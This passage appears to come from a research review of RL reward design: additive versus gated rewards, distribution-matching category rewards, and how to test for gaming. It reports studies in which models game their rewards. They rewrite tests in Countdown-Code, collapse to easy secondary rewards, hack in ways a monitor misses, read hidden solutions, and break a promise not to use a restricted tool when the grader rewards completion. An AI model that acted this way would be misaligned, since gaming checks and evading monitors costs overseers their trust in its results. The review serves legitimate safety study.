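Gao and colleagues tested this product on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with open-ended prompts. With λ = 2 and two rollouts per prompt, GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers in ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65. Raising λ from 0.25 to 2 made the training outputs more alike. With eight rollouts per prompt, the average number of distinct answers fell less, to 3.51.

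The corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each rollout according to how much it changes the group's average reward. The trained models gave about 4.55 distinct answers with either group size. With two rollouts per prompt, the quality score of a single answer was 8.51, compared with 9.04 for GRPO. These experiments used graded quality and distances in meaning, so the effect's size may differ for pass/fail correctness and category counts.

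### Tests of additive and gated rewards

Kulkarni and colleagues compared their four additive weights with the gated form. The table shows some of their results, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence from the peaked target (lower is better) and averaged over three random seeds.

| Reward form | GSM8K, squared L2 | GSM8K, reverse KL | CodeContests, squared L2 | CodeContests, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
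| Additive, α = 0.90 | 0.0236 | 0.0124 | 0.2178 | 0.0100 |
| Additive, α = 0.80 | 0.0210 | 0.0045 | 0.0819 | 0.0085 |
| Additive, α = 0.70 | 0.0681 | 0.0077 | 0.1110 | 0.0022 |
| Additive, α = 0.55 | 0.0617 | 0.0049 | 0.0554 | 0.0036 |
| Gated | 0.0267 | 0.0486 | 0.1056 | 0.0082 |

Overall, the additive form fitted all three peaked targets and the even target in programming more closely than the gated form did. The gated form fitted the even targets in mathematics more closely, but the difference was smaller than the error expected from estimating shares with so few samples.

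Giving the category reward more weight did not reliably improve the fit either. With squared L2 on GSM8K, lowering α from 0.80 to 0.70 tripled the divergence. A single seed that lost a category could explain this. The normalisation may also contribute, because α has no effect in groups where every answer is right, and most GSM8K answers are right. Kulkarni and colleagues pool accuracy over the four weights, so their results don't show how each weight affects accuracy.

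VARL multiplies correctness by the discriminator's score, and Damani and colleagues compared this product with the sum of the two. The choice made little difference in bug fixing, because small edits tend to look human and both forms encourage them. In Countdown-Code, where the policy can cheat by rewriting the test, the sum performed much worse. They attribute this to cheating outputs still earning a positive reward under the sum, whereas the product falls towards zero once the discriminator detects the cheating.

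GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group, so a positive reward for cheating doesn't necessarily reinforce it. Suppose the discriminator gives cheating outputs 0.09, honest solutions 0.96 and failed attempts 0.5, and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Under the product, an honest attempt earns 0.19 on average and cheating earns 0.09. Under the sum, an honest attempt earns 0.79 on average and cheating earns 1.09. If failed attempts looked as human as honest solutions, an honest attempt would average 1.16 under the sum, slightly more than cheating.

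### Multi-reward hacking

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a second reward is much easier to earn than correctness. In one setting, a model solving mathematics problems also earned a reward for writing fewer than 200 tokens. In another, it earned a reward for giving a negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in four attempts.

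| Training reward | Brief, 1.7B model | Brief, 4B model | Negative, 1.7B model | Negative, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 90% correctness, 10% other | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Equal weights, no division by standard deviation | 17.4% | 21.2% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
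| Each reward normalised separately | 15.1% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Reward only when both conditions hold | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Gated, with credit for correctness alone | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

When the distributional and correctness rewards were added with equal weights, the models trained for brevity ended up giving only a boxed answer of about nine tokens, with no working. The models trained for negative answers gave them almost every time. In programming, a reward for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds led to programs that exited immediately. Additive training also went wrong in a 30-billion-parameter model and two Llama models.

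Li and colleagues analysed a simplified policy that can either attempt the problem or pursue the easy reward. If we ignore outputs that earn both rewards and weight the two equally, an attempt that succeeds with probability ρ earns ρ on average, while the easy option always earns 1. They prove that GRPO's average update then leads to the easy option from any starting policy. A better optimiser would not help, because the easy option has the higher expected combined reward.

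A lower weight should help in principle. If the easy reward has weight *w* relative to correctness, attempting the problem gives a higher average reward whenever *w* is below ρ. But in a group with no right answers, GRPO gives the easy option the same advantage however small *w* is. For ρ = 0.3 and groups of eight, Li and colleagues calculated that a policy that mostly attempts the problem keeps doing so only if *w* is below about 0.21, while one that mostly pursues the easy reward continues to do so even at *w* = 0.001. In training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed into negative answers at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5, though later at lower weights. The larger model avoided this collapse at a weight of 0.1, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

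Their defence, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), gives the second reward only to right answers:

$$\frac{c\,(1 + \lambda a)}{1 + \lambda}$$

where *a* is 1 if the output satisfies the second condition and 0 otherwise. This is the gated form divided by a constant. With λ = 1, a right but long solution earns 0.5, a right and short one earns 1, and a wrong one earns nothing. TAG shortened solutions by 33% and 44% in the two models, compared with training on correctness alone, and solved between 2.8 and 5.3 percentage points fewer problems.

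Rewarding correct answers that miss the second condition seems essential. A reward given only when both conditions hold also gives wrong answers nothing, but it failed in three of the four cases. In the brevity setting, most full solutions were too long to earn any reward, so the policy learned to make short guesses that were occasionally right. VARL's reward is also a pure product, so a correct output earns almost nothing if the discriminator scores it near zero.

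TAG also includes a test for choosing which reward controls the gate. It trains a separate copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then selects the reward that moves its copy least from the original, measured by reverse KL divergence per token. The test selected correctness every time. A designer who already knows that correctness comes first can skip the test. Li and colleagues caution that a small change in the policy does not guarantee that a reward reflects what the designer wants, and their proofs cover only the case of two pass/fail rewards.

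Liu and colleagues found that gating, which gives the length reward only to right answers, had similar benefits with a looser limit of 4,000 tokens. Without gating, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, but lowering the weight had a steady, predictable effect once the reward was gated. With GDPO's separate normalisation, gating raised accuracy on the AIME competition from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

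None of these second rewards is distributional. A brevity reward favors short answers however common they become, while a category reward falls to zero when the category reaches its target share and is negative above it. This difference may explain why accuracy fell much less in Kulkarni and colleagues' additive runs, but those runs also used a KL penalty, which Li and colleagues' main runs did not. The collapses are therefore a reason for caution about additive rewards, but they don't show that a category reward would cause the same damage.

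### Choosing a form and a weight

The evidence favours gating when a policy can earn the second reward without solving the task. Correct answers should earn some reward on their own, and the factor 1 + λ*R* should stay positive. Squared L2 and forward KL rewards never fall below −1, so any λ below 1 keeps the factor positive. Jensen–Shannon rewards never fall below −0.35, so λ can be as high as about 2.8. Choosing λ for reverse KL takes more care, because the reward for an excluded category depends on the small number that replaces the zero in the target.

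The additive form is more useful when the policy rarely gets answers right in a category it is supposed to use. At the initial Go success rate of Kulkarni and colleagues' model, a group of 16 rollouts with a fifth in Go would contain an average of about 0.5 working Go programs, so a gated reward would have little to reinforce. An additive reward can still raise the share of Go, but it also rewards programs that fail.

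For an additive reward, the designer can use the target and the group size to calculate the largest possible gap between category rewards, then set the weight α above the break-even value. Right answers then score higher than wrong ones within each group, but this doesn't control the balance between groups if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. No single weight has worked across models and tasks, so choosing one requires trial runs. These need to track accuracy separately from the total reward, because in multi-reward hacking the total kept rising while accuracy collapsed.

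Both of Kulkarni and colleagues' forms count wrong answers when they measure category shares. If a fifth of all programs are in each language but C++ programs work three times as often as Go programs, there will be three times as many working programs in C++ as in Go. A designer who needs a particular mixture of working programs would have to measure the shares among those programs only. Even then, the count would include any wrong programs that the checker accepts.

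## What a matched statistic leaves unchecked

A category reward that counts wrong programs towards a language's share has a more general weakness. It depends on the policy only through a statistic, and many different policies have the same statistic. The probability of an output *y* in category *z* splits into two factors:

$$\pi(y) = P(z)\,\pi(y \mid z)$$

A distribution-matching reward sets a target for a category's share of outputs, but not for the mix of outputs within that category. If the target is for half of all solutions to be in Spanish, careful Spanish proofs and Spanish nonsense meet it equally well.

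Exact-match rewards leave a similar gap. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied the seemingly nonsensical wording that some models develop in their reasoning. Koller proved that training on pass/fail rewards permits unlimited drift toward such wording, while supervised training does not. In experiments, the drift arose when models learned reasoning tasks that the base model could not do.

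Training favours some of the policies that share a statistic over others. A KL penalty favours those that keep the reference model's proportions within each category. Traits that happen to be correlated with the reward also spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this by using GRPO to train a policy small enough to write out as a table of probabilities. Each possible action had a trait that did not affect its reward. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with reward and rarer when it correlated negatively, but a trait that no action had could not spread.

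Suppose 60% of a model's English solutions end by checking the result, but only 30% of its Spanish ones do. Moving the mixture from 90% English to 50% lowers the share of solutions with a check from 57% to 45%. This drop happens without the policy exploiting anything, and it can't be detected by counting languages.

### Sorting answers by prompt

A reward program could count languages over a whole batch of prompts, which gives less noisy shares than counting within each prompt's group of responses. But a policy can then meet a target of half Python and half Go by always using Go for one prompt and Python for another.

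This sorting can increase the correctness reward. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems, 90% of the policy's Python programs and 80% of its Go programs work. On hard ones, the figures are 50% and 10%. If the policy splits both the easy and the hard problems evenly between the languages, 57.5% of its programs work. If it uses Go for all the easy problems and Python for all the hard ones, 65% work, and half of all its programs are still in each language. A designer who wanted training data in both languages would then have no hard problems solved in Go.

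Kulkarni and colleagues avoid this incentive by counting within each prompt's group and using the same target for every prompt. However, their evaluation cannot show whether the policy sorts problems by language. It uses 200 new problems with four completions each. With four completions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from an even split among five languages is at least 0.075, yet the median divergences on mathematics were below 0.01. The published figures must therefore pool completions across problems, so a policy that chose one language per problem could have scored just as well.

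### Matching features one at a time

Suppose half of a policy's stories should be set in cities and half should have a first-person narrator. The policy can meet both targets by writing every city story in the first person and every country story in the third, which leaves out two of the four combinations of setting and narrator.

The number of unchecked combinations grows quickly with each added attribute. The short-story reward of Solati Dehkordi and Lampos covers nine genres, three styles and three tones, or 81 combinations. Specifying the share of every combination takes 80 numbers, because the last share follows from the others. Separate targets for genre, style and tone impose only 12 independent constraints on those shares. A policy could meet uniform targets for all three with nine stock plots, one per genre, with each style and each tone appearing in three of them. The reward for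 new names would discourage literal repetition, but the policy could reuse the plots with different names.

This example is also derived rather than observed. It has the same cause as the earlier example, in which a policy matched the average text features without producing any reference text. Counting all 81 combinations during training is impractical with groups of ten stories, but an evaluator with a larger sample could count pairs of features, such as the nine combinations of style and tone.

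The success rate within a category can also be off target even when the overall success rate and the category's share of outputs both match. If 60% of programs work and 20% are in Go, the Go programs could all work or all fail. In the first case, half of the other programs work, and in the second, three quarters do.

### Imitating the marks of a category

The reward depends on the label a classifier assigns to an output, which may differ from the output's true category. Suppose the classifier identifies Spanish solutions by their first sentence, and a model solves 70% of problems in English but 50% in Spanish. The model can write the first sentence in Spanish and the rest in English. These solutions earn the same category reward as real Spanish ones and are correct more often, so multiplying the category reward by correctness does not remove the incentive to produce them.

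A classifier's high agreement with people on ordinary text gives limited protection, because training can move the policy towards texts on which the classifier and people disagree. The Spanish example is hypothetical, but policies have exploited other learned scorers in this way. Translation models, for example, found a single text that scored well against any reference. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports related results from four games with built-in weaknesses, one of which involved a proxy metric. Models trained in these games often learned to exploit the weaknesses without being told to.

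### How many outputs a test needs

A single output can prove that a checker accepted a wrong answer. A distorted mixture becomes visible only across many outputs, each of which may be perfectly acceptable. If the target share is *p*₀ and the actual share is *p*₁, the number of independent outputs needed to detect the difference is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

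The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It takes about 194 outputs to distinguish 60% from 50%, 47 to distinguish 70% from 50%, and about 780 to distinguish 55% from 50%. A training group of 16 is far too small for such a test. Even a policy with an even mixture of two languages produces a split of 10 to 6, or a more uneven one, about 45% of the time.

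Testing many statistics requires still larger samples. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average when nothing is wrong. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests corrects for this, but telling 60% from 50% then requires a sample of about 370.

Rare errors in individual answers also take many outputs to find. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of a policy's outputs, an evaluator must examine about 300 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding a wrongly accepted one. But the evaluator can then confirm the error from that output alone.

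### Testing for gaming

One useful test is to measure statistics that the reward does not include. If a policy trained on genre counts also comes closer to human stories in pacing and sentence length, it has probably learned more than the genre labels. These statistics should stay out of the reward, because they become weaker evidence once the policy is trained on them.

Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested what happens when an imperfect monitor for reward hacking becomes part of the reward. Penalising flagged outputs led models to hack in ways the monitor missed. Cloud's alternative, GRAFT, still trains on the flagged outputs but confines the resulting changes to a separate set of parameters. Removing those parameters after training reduced or stopped the hacking while preserving the improvement on the task. The models had between 135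 million and 8 billion parameters.

A few completions per prompt are enough to test for sorting. Two completions of the same problem share a language 20% of the time if the policy mixes five languages evenly on every problem, and always if it assigns one language to each problem. Four completions for each of 200 problems provide 1,200 pairs, enough to distinguish these two policies easily. Kulkarni and colleagues' evaluation design would therefore support this test without new samples.

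Accuracy should also be measured within each category, on the same problems. An evaluator can have the policy solve every problem once in each language, which prevents it from using its weaker languages only on easy problems. A second evaluation, without language instructions, can then measure how the policy behaves when it chooses the language. These comparisons need large samples too. To tell a 20% success rate in Go from a 15% one, an evaluator needs about 900 Go programs from each of two models. An evaluation with 800 outputs, divided evenly among five languages, contains only 160 in Go.

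A trusted checker, either people or a stronger model, can help detect disguised categories by labeling a random sample of outputs at several points in training. Falling agreement between these labels and the classifier's suggests that the policy is exploiting the classifier. In Countdown-Code, a growing gap between passing the test and getting the arithmetic right revealed cheating in the same way. About 86 outputs are enough to detect a fall in agreement from 90% to 80%.

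### Environments with planted exploits

Evaluators usually have to decide after the fact whether a model cheated. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) plant the exploits themselves, so they don't have to rely on human or model judges. They added a mock file system to TextArena, a collection of text-based games, and wrote code that flags particular actions as hacks. In a word-guessing game, for example, a hidden file contains the answer, and the code records a hack if the model opens it.

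The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, with five runs of three consecutive games for each pairing of model and game. The table shows the share of runs in which a model used each exploit at least once.

| Exploit | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Use a bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Read an opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
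| Edit text shown to an opponent | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

How often a model used one exploit did not predict how often it used another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used bugs least often but edited the opponent's text most often. Each model's rate for bugs comes from only about 25 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

In separate experiments with five models, hacking generally became more common as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. In runs of ten consecutive word games, models that had hacked once almost always did so again.

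Code checks each action, so the results do not depend on a judge's opinion, but the method detects only the exploits its designers planted. It also counts any reading of the hidden file as a hack, even if the model then ignores the answer.

The method would not detect a distorted mixture, since no single action is wrong. It could be adapted to distributional rewards by planting a known flaw in the category classifier, such as accepting a false language label, and counting how often the policy exploits it. The code would have to compare many outputs to detect sorting or missing combinations.

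### Learning the behaviour or pursuing the reward

A policy that behaves as intended may have learned the behaviour itself, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards. The two can look identical as long as the grader rewards what the designer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

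Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests is hacking, but it may do so by habit, without any representation of a grader. A reward-seeker may behave well whenever it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. In one example, a prompt asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number but also contained data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

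To measure reward-seeking, the researchers trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If *f* is a style and ¬*f* its opposite, the grader gap is

$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer } \neg f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } \neg f,\ \text{users prefer } f)$$

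If a model uses a style 70% of the time when the grader prefers it and 40% of the time when the users do, the gap is 30 percentage points. The conflict between the two preferences is important because, in earlier trials that stated only one preference, models often inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. A shift towards the grader's preference could therefore have been an attempt to serve the user.

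The method gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. The researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each model's gap favoured the party it was trained to please. In a separate test on a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

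*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies the method to several stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The average grader gap on 14 coding evaluations tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

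| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards task completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These results are evidence that the later model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. They do not show that reinforcement learning always has this effect. The size of the trend varied between evaluations, and the researchers could not rule out unnoticed differences between the two sets of documents. A replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on pass/fail rewards.

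Differences in training may help explain such conflicting results. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which training pressures make a trait more common. Training variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, greater variety can compensate for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking.

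A rule in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps illustrate why. Under GRPO, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its share of rollouts multiplied by its average advantage. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut, which appears in 1% of that environment's rollouts, while reasoning about the grader appears in 0.1% of rollouts in every environment. If both earn the same advantage and each environment supplies the same number of rollouts, reasoning about the grader gains weight faster than any single shortcut once there are more than ten environments. If it initially appeared in only 0.01% of rollouts, there would have to be more than 100 environments.

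Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

Neither the o3 experiment nor the Olmo replication compares exact-match rewards with distributional ones, so they leave open which kind encourages more reward-seeking. The effect could go either way. Category rewards become equal when the mixture reaches its target, which removes the distributional incentive to reason about the grader. But a target such as "never use English or Chinese" may have no connection to the user's request, so knowing what the grader rewards could be especially useful. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, one with each kind of reward, and comparing their grader gaps.
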